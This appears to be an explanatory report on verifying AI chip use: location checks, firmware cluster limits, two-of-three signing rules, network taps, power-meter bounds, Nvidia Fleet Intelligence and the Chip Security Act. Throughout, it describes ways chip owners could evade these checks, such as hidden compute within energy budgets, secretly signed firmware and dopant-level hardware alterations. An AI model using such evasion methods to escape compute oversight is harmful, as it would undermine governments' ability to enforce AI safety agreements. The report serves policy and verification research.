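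Supporters of chip security rules reply that reporting is different from disabling. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends a bill that would require companies to verify where exported chips are, and says the bill does not require a kill switch. Software would estimate each chip's location to within about 50 miles by timing a signal, and a chip in the wrong country would keep working. The group says this is unlike the Clipper Chip because it needs no new hardware, it cannot read anyone's data, and companies would run it openly instead of relying on secret algorithms. It adds that data center operators already monitor each GPU's power use and temperature, which can reveal more about a customer's work than a rough location.

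The same distinction applies to firmware that only reports the size of a cluster. However, counting connections is more intrusive than checking a location, because the firmware has to monitor which chips exchange data. The distinction also depends on future updates, because whoever can install a counter through a signed update could later install an off-switch the same way. A foreign buyer therefore has to trust a promise that future updates won't add one.

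### Reporting without the power to disable

One answer is to build the system without the power to disable hardware. Aarne and Petrie point out that with verification alone, owners know what they are being asked to prove and can refuse. Other countries or the courts then decide how to respond.

They use a simple model to examine whether rival blocs would keep to such an agreement. Each bloc values the agreement at 1 and winning an AI race at *W*. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*, and the bloc that breaks the agreement first wins with probability *q* if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Breaking the agreement pays only if

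*W* × (1 − *c*) × *q* > 1

With *c* = 10%, a bloc would need a 74% chance of winning if *W* = 1.5 but only 56% if *W* = 2, so the result depends heavily on how much governments want to win.

In this model, automatic enforcement can make an agreement less stable. A bloc that secretly defeated the firmware on its own chips would gain a lead while its rivals' chips remained restricted. If the chips only report, the rivals can respond as soon as they detect the violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, provided it reduced the risks enough. But it could also collapse faster, because everyone would already have unrestricted chips.

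*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a form of licensing that gives the regulator information but no veto. A few of the owner's chips sign licenses for all the others, and the regulator monitors every message to and from those few. The owner can license all 1,200 of its chips, but the regulator finds out about each license. A chip at a secret site would also have to send its requests to the monitored chips. The main danger for the owner is sabotage of the signing chips, so it would need to keep spares in a secure place.

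### Open designs and unexplained numbers

Publishing the firmware would let owners check that it only counts and reports. They could compile the code and compare its fingerprint with the one in the chip's attestation. Aarne and Petrie suggest OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for security hardware, and seL4 as possible starting points. They expect a patient, open process to produce safer designs than commercial development, in which companies rush to release new chips and customers have little ability to judge their security.

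Even published firmware could contain weaknesses that look like ordinary design choices. Aarne and Petrie mention two US cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, that people have suspected the National Security Agency (NSA) of deliberately weakening. They propose that rival countries design the critical parts together and justify every choice as they make it.

Doubts can last a long time without such a justification. The NSA supplied the "seed" numbers behind the elliptic curves used for cryptography in another US standard, adopted in 2000, but did not explain where the numbers came from, and some people suspected a backdoor. In 2023, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer.

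A published record of how the NSA generated the numbers could have prevented much of the suspicion. Firmware for a cluster limit would contain similar constants, for example in its signature checks and proof system. Its designers could derive them by a public procedure that leaves them no room to choose the values, such as hashing an agreed sentence.

### Audits and imaging

Independent auditors can look for mistakes and hidden functions that the designers missed or left in. But security researchers interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* thought that hardware companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products, and as of mid-2025 Nvidia had no program that paid outsiders for finding flaws. Companies with such programs rarely offer more than $100,000. A company with 1,200 chips, which would cost $36 million at $30,000 each, might pay far more than that for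 a flaw that let it cheat.

Auditors also have to establish that the chip runs the code they audited. Attestation cannot fully prove this, because the firmware that starts the chip also measures itself and could report a false fingerprint. Auditors may have to remove the memory that holds the chip's first instructions and read it under a microscope.

Auditors can examine the circuits in a similar way. Laboratories already strip chips one layer at a time, scan each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory could work on many copies at once, stripping each to a different layer. The process destroys the chips, so auditors can only test a sample.

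Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000. If a fraction *p* of devices goes to the laboratory and *n* devices contain a hidden function, the chance of sampling at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one device in 1,000 is tested, the chance of sampling at least one of 1,000 altered devices is 63%. (The footnote for this figure describes the formula as the chance of sampling none, but the figure is right.) With 1,200 altered devices the chance is 70%, and testing one device in 400 would raise it to 95%. At $30,000 per chip, the chips destroyed by testing at that higher rate would add about $75 to the cost of each one sold, not counting the laboratory work. But if somebody altered only two chips to link a pair of pods, testing one in 1,000 would have a 0.2% chance of sampling at least one of them.

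Random delivery helps protect against small numbers of altered chips. If nobody can predict which customer will get which chip, a spy in the factory cannot easily send two altered chips to a particular company. Aarne and Petrie also propose placing inspectors in the factory, having a different organization test the chips, and randomly assigning production lines to testing sites, so that an attacker would have to get past all of these measures.

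Countries that do not trust a joint design could each build their own guarantee processor, and every device would contain both. The device would act only when the two processors agreed and would lock down when they did not. Neither side could then use a backdoor in its own processor to get around the rules. However, each side would have a kill switch, because it could lock down the device by making its own processor disagree. Aarne and Petrie estimate that duplication might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%. The two processors would also need an enclosure that both sides trust, or two enclosures, one inside the other.

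### A two-of-three signature rule

None of these checks limits what the holder of the update key does later. The obvious remedy is to require several signatures for each update. Suppose three blocs of countries, A, B and C, each hold one update key, and every chip accepts new firmware signed with any two of the keys. The company with 1,200 chips is in bloc A.

Any two of the three blocs can change the rules, but no bloc can do so alone. If A refuses to sign a lower limit, B and C can adopt it anyway, and if A loses its key, they can still repair a security flaw. However, B and C could also collude to cut the limit for A's chips from 1,000 to 100, or to slow down a type of chip that mainly A uses.

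A could tell its companies not to install the new firmware. To prevent owners from ignoring updates, Aarne and Petrie would make each version expire after a set time, such as three months. Chips without a current version would lock down or return to a restrictive set of basic rules. If two blocs stopped signing altogether, the firmware on every chip would eventually expire, including on their own.

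The blocs can avoid this by setting a separate rule for extending the current version when they cannot agree on a new one. The number of signatures has different effects in the two cases:

| Signatures needed | For new rules | For extending the current rules |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | Any bloc can rewrite the rules alone | Chips expire only if all three refuse, but any bloc can secretly keep old rules alive |
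| Two of three | Any two blocs can impose rules on the third | One refusal does no harm, but any two blocs can threaten a shutdown |
| Three of three | Every bloc has a veto | Any bloc can shut down every chip by refusing |

Aarne and Petrie's basic proposal requires all three signatures for new rules and a majority, here two, for extensions. B and C could no longer impose a limit of 100 on A, and A could not stop everyone's chips by itself. But the bloc least worried about AI would decide how strict the rules could become. A bloc that found a way around the firmware could also veto the fix and keep its advantage. Aarne and Petrie still expect major powers to insist on a veto.

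Key holders could also sign firmware in secret. B and C might publicly agree to a stricter version, then privately sign an extension of the old one and install it in their own secret data centers. Their chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Attestation would show which version each known chip was running, but B and C could claim that the chips at the secret sites had been lost. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping the signing keys in devices that number every signature and will not sign two conflicting versions, though they leave the details to further research. Buterin's pause switch addresses a similar problem by requiring proof that signatures are public.

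A low threshold for issuing licenses protects chip owners. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused. This would protect the company from a hostile foreign government, but it would also make the limit useless if A wanted to shield its own company, since A could keep licensing all 1,200 chips.

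Several signatures also partly answer Nvidia's objection about a single point of failure. If each key had a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that thieves would get at least two of the three is

3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

That is about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. The improvement would be much smaller if the blocs kept their keys in the same model of secure device, because one flaw could expose all three. The improvement would disappear if the chips' own signature check had a bug.

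### Keys for batches and limits on future rules

Separate keys for different batches of chips, which Petrie suggests for licensing, also reduce the damage from a theft. With 100 equal batches, a thief who stole one license key could unlock 1% of the chips. If the manufacturer mixed the batches before delivery, the company would have about 12 chips from each, so the stolen key would be of little use to it. If the stolen key were an update key, even 12 chips might be too many, because the thief could install any firmware on them and two such chips are enough to link separate pods. Batch keys also don't restrain an authority that legitimately holds all of them.

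An owner who does not trust the manufacturer would want to remove its power to sign updates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that cryptographic systems commonly allow this through key revocation, which makes a device permanently reject an old key. The chip could then accept updates only from the three blocs. Revocation would not remove any second key that the manufacturer had hidden in the circuits, so owners would still need audits and imaging.

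The signers could also agree in advance that nobody would have certain powers. One version, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights, would always let chips in small enough clusters with slow outside connections run any program, regardless of later updates. In another version, rules could only become looser, and owners could ignore any update they disliked. This would protect the company from a surprise limit of 100, but the authorities could not respond to a newly discovered danger or force anyone to repair a flaw. Both restrictions on the signers are fairly easy to state, but a rule that future updates must not disadvantage any country would be much harder to write in code.

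### Doing without trusted chips

Some researchers think the effort to build trustworthy chips is misplaced. Cankaya's 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make AI chips that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides would accept and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

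Cankaya also doubts that imaging would find every hidden function. In one experiment, researchers altered only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. The circuit layout stayed the same, so the alteration was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, however, cites work suggesting that laboratories could find such alterations if they knew where to look.

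Cankaya's system builds on the hashing device at the edge of a data center described earlier. It relies on network taps and on each side using its own computers to check the other's. The process has two stages. The first runs all the time:

1. A tap at the boundary of a group of AI servers hashes all traffic that enters or leaves, without interpreting it.
2. The tap sends the hashes to the inspecting side over an optical fiber. A splitter in the fiber gives the owner an identical copy, so the owner can recalculate the hashes and check that the tap sent nothing else.
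3. The owner's equipment receives the light signal and sends it out again at changed times, which removes any message hidden in the timing. A second splitter lets the inspectors check that the hashes themselves are unchanged.
4. The owner stores the original data and a list of what the servers were doing.

The second stage takes place only for a random sample:

1. The inspectors choose some hashes and send their choice through a one-way link.
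2. The owner puts the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data center, with no outside network connection.
3. At least three computers in the room check the data against the hashes and repeat the recorded computation. The owner trusts one of them, the inspectors another and a third party the third.
4. The computers compare their results. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and if they disagree, nothing leaves and both sides investigate.

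The computers do not each have to be both secure and powerful. A small, simple machine can hand the heavy calculation to an ordinary AI chip without revealing the answer the owner claimed, so a rigged chip cannot just return that answer.

Repeating the computation exactly is difficult because AI chips round their results, and adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. Cankaya argues that the owner can make this possible by recording the hardware, the software, the model, how the work was divided, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step.

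As with the earlier device, random checks keep the cost down, and the number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data center. A zero-knowledge proof could eventually replace the sealed room, but these proofs are still slow. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

To check a cluster limit, inspectors could count the chips inside each boundary when they install the taps. If the company split its 1,200 chips into two groups of 600 and used both for one training run, the groups would exchange large amounts of data that it could not explain as answers to customers. The company might try to avoid the taps with hidden radio signals or signals through the power lines. Cankaya thinks shielding and jamming could keep such channels below a few kilobits per second. At 1 kilobit per second, sending the 140 gigabytes of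 gradients for a model with 70 billion weights would take about 35 years.

Training runs inside a single boundary are harder to check. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a model by itself, so the tap only has to handle ordinary network traffic. A training run on 1,000 chips needs either a larger boundary or taps on the very fast links between its chips.

Nobody has yet built much of this system, including the tap's traffic-cleaning component in the simple, fixed circuits that Cankaya wants. It is also unclear how much of a data center's traffic an owner could fully explain. A mismatch might come from a software bug instead of cheating, and an owner who could blame bugs would have less to fear from inspectors. Like the earlier device, the system depends on physical monitoring and cannot cover an undeclared data center.

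The approaches therefore move trust to different places:

| Approach | What the owner has to trust | What the inspectors have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware on the AI chip | The key holders, and that the firmware has no hidden functions | The manufacturer, the key holders and the chip's resistance to its owner |
| Jointly designed guarantee processor | The joint design, the factory checks and the signature rule | The same, plus the sealed enclosure |
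| Taps and repeated computation | The splitters, the sealed room and its own computer | The splitters, the guards, and its own taps and computer |
| Power meters | That the readings do not give away its secrets | The meters, and estimates of how much energy each operation uses |

Taps are easier to add to existing data centers and easier for two hostile governments to accept, since neither has to trust the other's chips. Firmware gives more detail about what a chip is doing and needs fewer people on site. A company dealing with its own government might reasonably prefer firmware, because it already buys chips from a manufacturer it trusts and would not want inspections like those of international arms control in its data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats chip features, taps and physical sensors as separate layers, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. It adds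 three more layers that rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

### How much computation a power meter can rule out

Power meters seem attractive because every operation uses energy and the meter can sit outside the chip, beyond the firmware's reach. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, November 2026) tests how well this works against an owner trying to cheat. The owner declares some work, and the inspectors confirm by other means that it ran. They then ask how much extra work could have run without making the total energy look suspicious.

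However, the energy per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, the most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. Most of the difference came from the number format, since 32-bit calculations need more circuitry than 8-bit ones. The values being multiplied also changed energy use by a factor of almost two, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. An owner can declare ordinary work, run it with numbers that take less energy to process, and use the saved energy for something else.

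Let *h* be the declared work as a share of what the chip could do at full speed. The hidden work, measured in the same way, can be no more than the smaller of

[(*r*₁ − *r*₀)*h* + *u*] / *c*  and  *g*(1 − *h*)

The first limit comes from energy. Here *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, *c* is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and *u* is the uncertainty about the chip's idle power, spread over the operations it could perform. The second limit comes from time, because hidden work must fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Here *g* is how much faster the hidden work can run.

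For declared work in a 16-bit format, the measurements gave *r*₁ = 2.19, *r*₀ = 1.10, *c* = 0.51 and *u* ≈ 0.13, all in trillionths of a joule. Hidden 8-bit work can run twice as fast, so *g* = 2. In the worst case, the chip declares 42% of its capacity and both limits are about 1.16. The meter therefore cannot rule out that the chip performed more hidden operations than it could have performed in the declared format at full capacity.

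This is a cautious upper limit, because a single program may not be able to reach all the extremes at once. So Kimpson and colleagues also built an actual attack. They paired an honest run with a cheating run that used the same total energy but hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

If inspectors repeat the declared work on their own hardware and measure its energy use, the upper limit falls from 1.16 to 0.34. If the hidden work must also be realistic AI computation, which took at least 2.53 trillionths of a joule per operation in the tests, the limit falls to 0.071. Excluding the idle power of a cold chip lowers it to 0.059. But inspectors need to know the chip's clock speed to reach any of these three lower limits, and no method of establishing it is ready for use when the owner is uncooperative. Without the clock speed, repeating the work leaves the limit at about 1. An antenna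 beside the rack might pick up the clock's radio signal.

The study measured single A100s using the chips' own energy counters rather than an outside meter, and it gives no formula for a whole data center. If the results carried over to 1,000 chips, the demonstrated attack would hide the work of 410 of them, and in the best case the work of 59 could still be hidden. Neither figure shows which chips are connected to each other.

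Power meters look more useful for checking chips that a company declares idle. With *h* = 0, the company can hide work only within the uncertainty about idle power, which is about 5% of a chip's capacity for realistic AI computation. If it claimed that 200 of its 1,200 chips were idle, it could hide roughly the work of 10 chips.

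## What current chips, products and laws provide

In December 2026, a government that wanted to limit clusters to 1,000 chips would have to start with the chips on sale, Nvidia's monitoring software and US export law. These provide much of the necessary cryptography and a way to check where chips are, but no trustworthy count of how many chips are working together.

### Features of current chips

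Nvidia's H100 has most of what a chip needs to prove its identity and what firmware it is running. By Petrie's reading of Nvidia's documentation, this includes secure boot and rollback protection. A secret key built into each chip lets it attest to its identity, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration on H100s. In confidential-computing mode, the H100 also encrypts its PCIe traffic.

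The H100 does not have a reliable record of its own use. Monfared and colleagues note that a server's operator can reset its counters and that it lacks a sealed log, which the owner could not alter or erase. Weekly proofs of cluster size would need such a log to cover the days between reports. The paper also notes that the chip lacks a private rate limit, which would cap its use without exposing the user's work.

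Monfared and colleagues note that confidential computing does not guarantee control over the firmware or an account of the resources used, even if both the server and the GPU use it.

Nvidia has since released two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Blackwell has better security and attestation than the H100, according to TRT World, and Nvidia advertises that it can encrypt NVLink traffic. That would help with encrypted cluster formation, which needs protected links between chips. Monfared and colleagues' list describes the H100, so it may not fully apply to the newer chips. However, the advertised improvements do not include a sealed log or a private rate limit.

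### How ready the missing parts are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates its 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already have products or working prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to being built.

| Mechanism | Rating |
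|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records of who uses which chips | Currently deployable |
| Recognizing training from power use and network traffic | Currently deployable with cooperative providers, near-term against evasion |
| Limiting cluster size with equipment outside the chips | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Attesting that training stayed below a threshold | Requires R&D |
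| Limiting cluster size inside the chips | Speculative |

The survey's highest ratings depend on cooperation. Programs that classify workloads have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. The survey rates counting operations lower because, although the H100 has counters, nobody has built a tamper-resistant version. It suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic rules where providers cooperate, and using sealed guarantee processors where a regulator needs more assurance.

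These ratings may be somewhat pessimistic, since the survey uses the more cautious assessment wherever its sources disagree. Petrie's firmware licenses, for example, avoid the hardest part of metering by counting clock cycles instead of operations. But his design limits how long a chip runs, and the mechanism closest to the 1,000-chip rule has the lowest rating in the table.

### Fleet Intelligence

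Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, software that tracks data-center GPUs, is the existing product closest to the reporting part of the proposal. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. It is free for the GPUs' owners and operators, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

The owner installs an open-source agent, a program that runs in the background on each server. The agent reads data from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia, where the owner can view it. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes what it collects:

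- an inventory of the GPUs and their locations, by site and by server
- power use, including short spikes, and signs of overheating
- how busy the GPUs and their memory are
- the performance of the links between servers
- whether the servers have the same drivers and settings

Fleet Intelligence reports location and inventory, but none of its described functions counts the chips working on one job or checks that count against a limit. If a company had 1,200 chips at one site, the inventory would show 1,200 whether they formed one cluster or ten. An analyst might guess which chips were working together by looking for those whose power use and network traffic rose and fell at the same time.

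Such a guess would be weak evidence against an owner who wanted to cheat, because the agent is open-source and runs on the owner's servers, where the owner could modify it. For Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service includes attestation, which confirms that the components are genuine and their configuration is intact, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A genuine chip with the right configuration could still be part of an oversized cluster. The service also supports the H100's generation, but without this attestation.

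The software also discloses far more than a cluster alert would need, because power and utilization data can reveal when a company starts a large job. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. But customers who use the service must still send their data to a cloud that Nvidia runs.

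Fleet Intelligence cannot disable or slow a chip, which is consistent with Nvidia's opposition to kill switches. If Nvidia found a smuggled GPU through the service, it could not use the service to turn it off.

The software was voluntary at first, so a smuggler could decline to install it. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had made it a requirement for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, which get preferred access to its chips. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the purpose is to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites after delivery.

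Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for refusing. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Even if each covered GPU were as powerful as three H100s, 100,000 of them would be about 2% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

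### How signal delay indicates location

A chip inside a data center usually cannot pick up GPS signals, which are also easy to fake. Location checks instead measure how long the chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no farther away than

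distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A signal can travel at most 150 kilometers and back in one millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometers and cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds, or about 26 through optical fiber, where light is slower.

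The location check is better at confirming that a chip is in the right place than at detecting one that is not. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone has extracted the chip's key and answers from a machine near the server. A slow reply does not prove that the chip has been moved, because network congestion adds delay and every millisecond the chip spends on its signature adds 150 kilometers to the possible distance.

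Precise location checks need servers near the chips. Transformer cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The demonstration on H100s used rented Google servers, which suggests that existing data centers could provide many of the servers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia's version could estimate which country a chip was in.

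This technique and a cluster report both use a key in each chip, a nonce and a server that checks the reply. But this technique does not measure connections between chips, so 1,200 chips within 50 miles of each other could form one cluster or belong to a dozen unrelated companies.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already used firmware to slow its chips when they are used for a particular task. In early 2021, people were buying so many gaming GPUs to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum that gamers struggled to find any. That February, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limit that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved mining speed, while games ran normally. The limit depended on the chip, its firmware and the driver, the software that lets a computer use the GPU. Nvidia said a secure check among the three would stop owners from removing the limit.

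In March 2021, Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that removed the limit on Ethereum mining speed from some cards. In May, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made cards of several other models. By August, mining programs had recovered about 70% of full speed on limited cards, and in May 2022, about 15 months after the launch, a program restored full speed on most of them. The limit lost most of its purpose that September, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

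This episode shows the risk of attacks that are easy to repeat. Once someone had written a program that got around the limit, anyone with a suitable card could download it. The attackers were also far weaker than the secret billion-dollar project Petrie has in mind. The mistaken driver shows that a manufacturer can undermine its own rule even if the chip checks signatures well.

A data center with 100,000 chips is easier to inspect than a gamer's home, so a cluster limit would be easier to check than Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining. But Nvidia put the mining limit only on new cards, and owners of older cards had no reason to install firmware that would slow mining. A government that wanted to limit chips already in use would need some way to make their owners install the new firmware.

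### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on chip security, the Chip Security Act, deals with smuggling. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025. The original Senate version would have required exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

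Its sponsors then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. The amendment offered in the House in June 2026, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published, gives the Commerce Department a year to issue final rules. Exported data-center AI chips would need a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to check whether someone has illegally diverted them to a prohibited country. The mechanism could be any of the following:

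- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from a US company, or another the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- a signal-delay check using software or firmware
- another method that the department finds good enough

An exporter could therefore comply without any new firmware. But audits have weaknesses. Exame reports that in March US prosecutors accused smugglers of using replica servers to fool inspectors. A signed reply would be harder to fake, because a replica would not have the original chip's secret key.

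The final rules could also require a report to the government whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited countries, with reasonable time for repairs. This resembles treating a missing report as an alarm, but the failure would concern a chip's location, not the size of a cluster.

The amendment does not direct the department to require kill switches, other features that could hinder a chip's functions, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Its rules would not apply to chips in the United States, so an American company could build a cluster of any size there without being affected. The department would have to study stronger mechanisms within two years, including protection against tampering and unauthorized use, and could require them up to two years after that. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, a requirement based on the first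 study could come as late as 2030.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But US Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could meet the requirements but had never put this in writing, according to a summary by Infobae. Nvidia did not comment. The Center for AI Safety objects that trade associations want proof that the technology works on a global scale before they allow the deployment that could provide that proof.

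The association's objection is weaker now that Nvidia requires some customers to use Fleet Intelligence, the kind of technology that the industry called untested. Fleet Intelligence remains unproven against determined smugglers. The bill is also less demanding than before, because it allows twice as much time to comply and permits audits as an alternative to tracking.

As of December 5, 2026, the bill is close to passing but not yet law. Its current version would require location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. In early November, the Trump administration had discussed the bill with lawmakers but not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that on December 3, the last congressional leader whose approval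 it needed agreed to include it in the final defense bill. Both chambers still have to pass the defense bill, as they have every year for half a century.

### Licensing plans and rules about clusters

In 2027, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. Each chip would have to check its license before connecting. Reuters reported in 2025 that he was already planning a bill to track chips and prevent those without a proper export license from starting up.

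This is the closest any of these bills comes to disabling hardware, but the trigger would be a missing license. A company with valid licenses for all 1,200 of its chips could connect them freely unless the licenses set a limit. Regulators could add such a limit later, although the chips would need a trustworthy way to count their connections.

US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters with a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 50,000 H100s doing 8-bit calculations would have reached that capacity. The government had no independent technical way to check the companies' reports.

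A newer rule, in effect since November 19, 2026, covers computing power that Chinese companies use abroad. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that exporters need a license for certain shipments to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. A data center may also need one if it starts using chips it already has for this purpose. The rule applies based partly on the amount of computing power, but enforcement relies on licenses and business records and does not require the chips to detect anything.

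No known law in force requires AI chips to report the size of a cluster, or to slow down or stop when the cluster gets too large, and the Chip Security Act would not add such a requirement.

### How long changes would take

Petrie estimated in 2024 that adding licensing to existing chips through firmware would take about a year. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thinks location checks could be deployed in as little as six months. Nvidia's experience with Fleet Intelligence roughly fits these estimates. General release came five months after the announcement, and the requirement for overseas cloud companies came nearly seven months after that. But Fleet Intelligence is ordinary software, which is easier to change than firmware that has to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

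New hardware would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years. Manufacturers would need one to four years to add the new circuits to all leading chips, and older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, chips with the new circuits would displace the older ones between mid-2030 and late 2034. Older chips would stay useful for longer if the world's stock of AI chips grew more slowly than it has so far, because they would then make up more of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar forecast for on-chip meters, in which development takes 18 months to four years and the chips take another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

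Adding a separate device to existing servers might be faster. Petrie and Aarne point out that each tray in Nvidia's NVL72 racks has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty, and that a monitoring device could plug into one and read the GPU's memory. But Nvidia's current confidential computing, which protects customers' data, blocks such access, so Nvidia would have to change it first.

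Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG devices to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies plan to build huge data centers between 2025 and 2030 and may use them for AI development afterward. Integrated hardware can no longer be ready by then, but a firmware update might still reach many chips by the end of 2027 if Nvidia cooperated.
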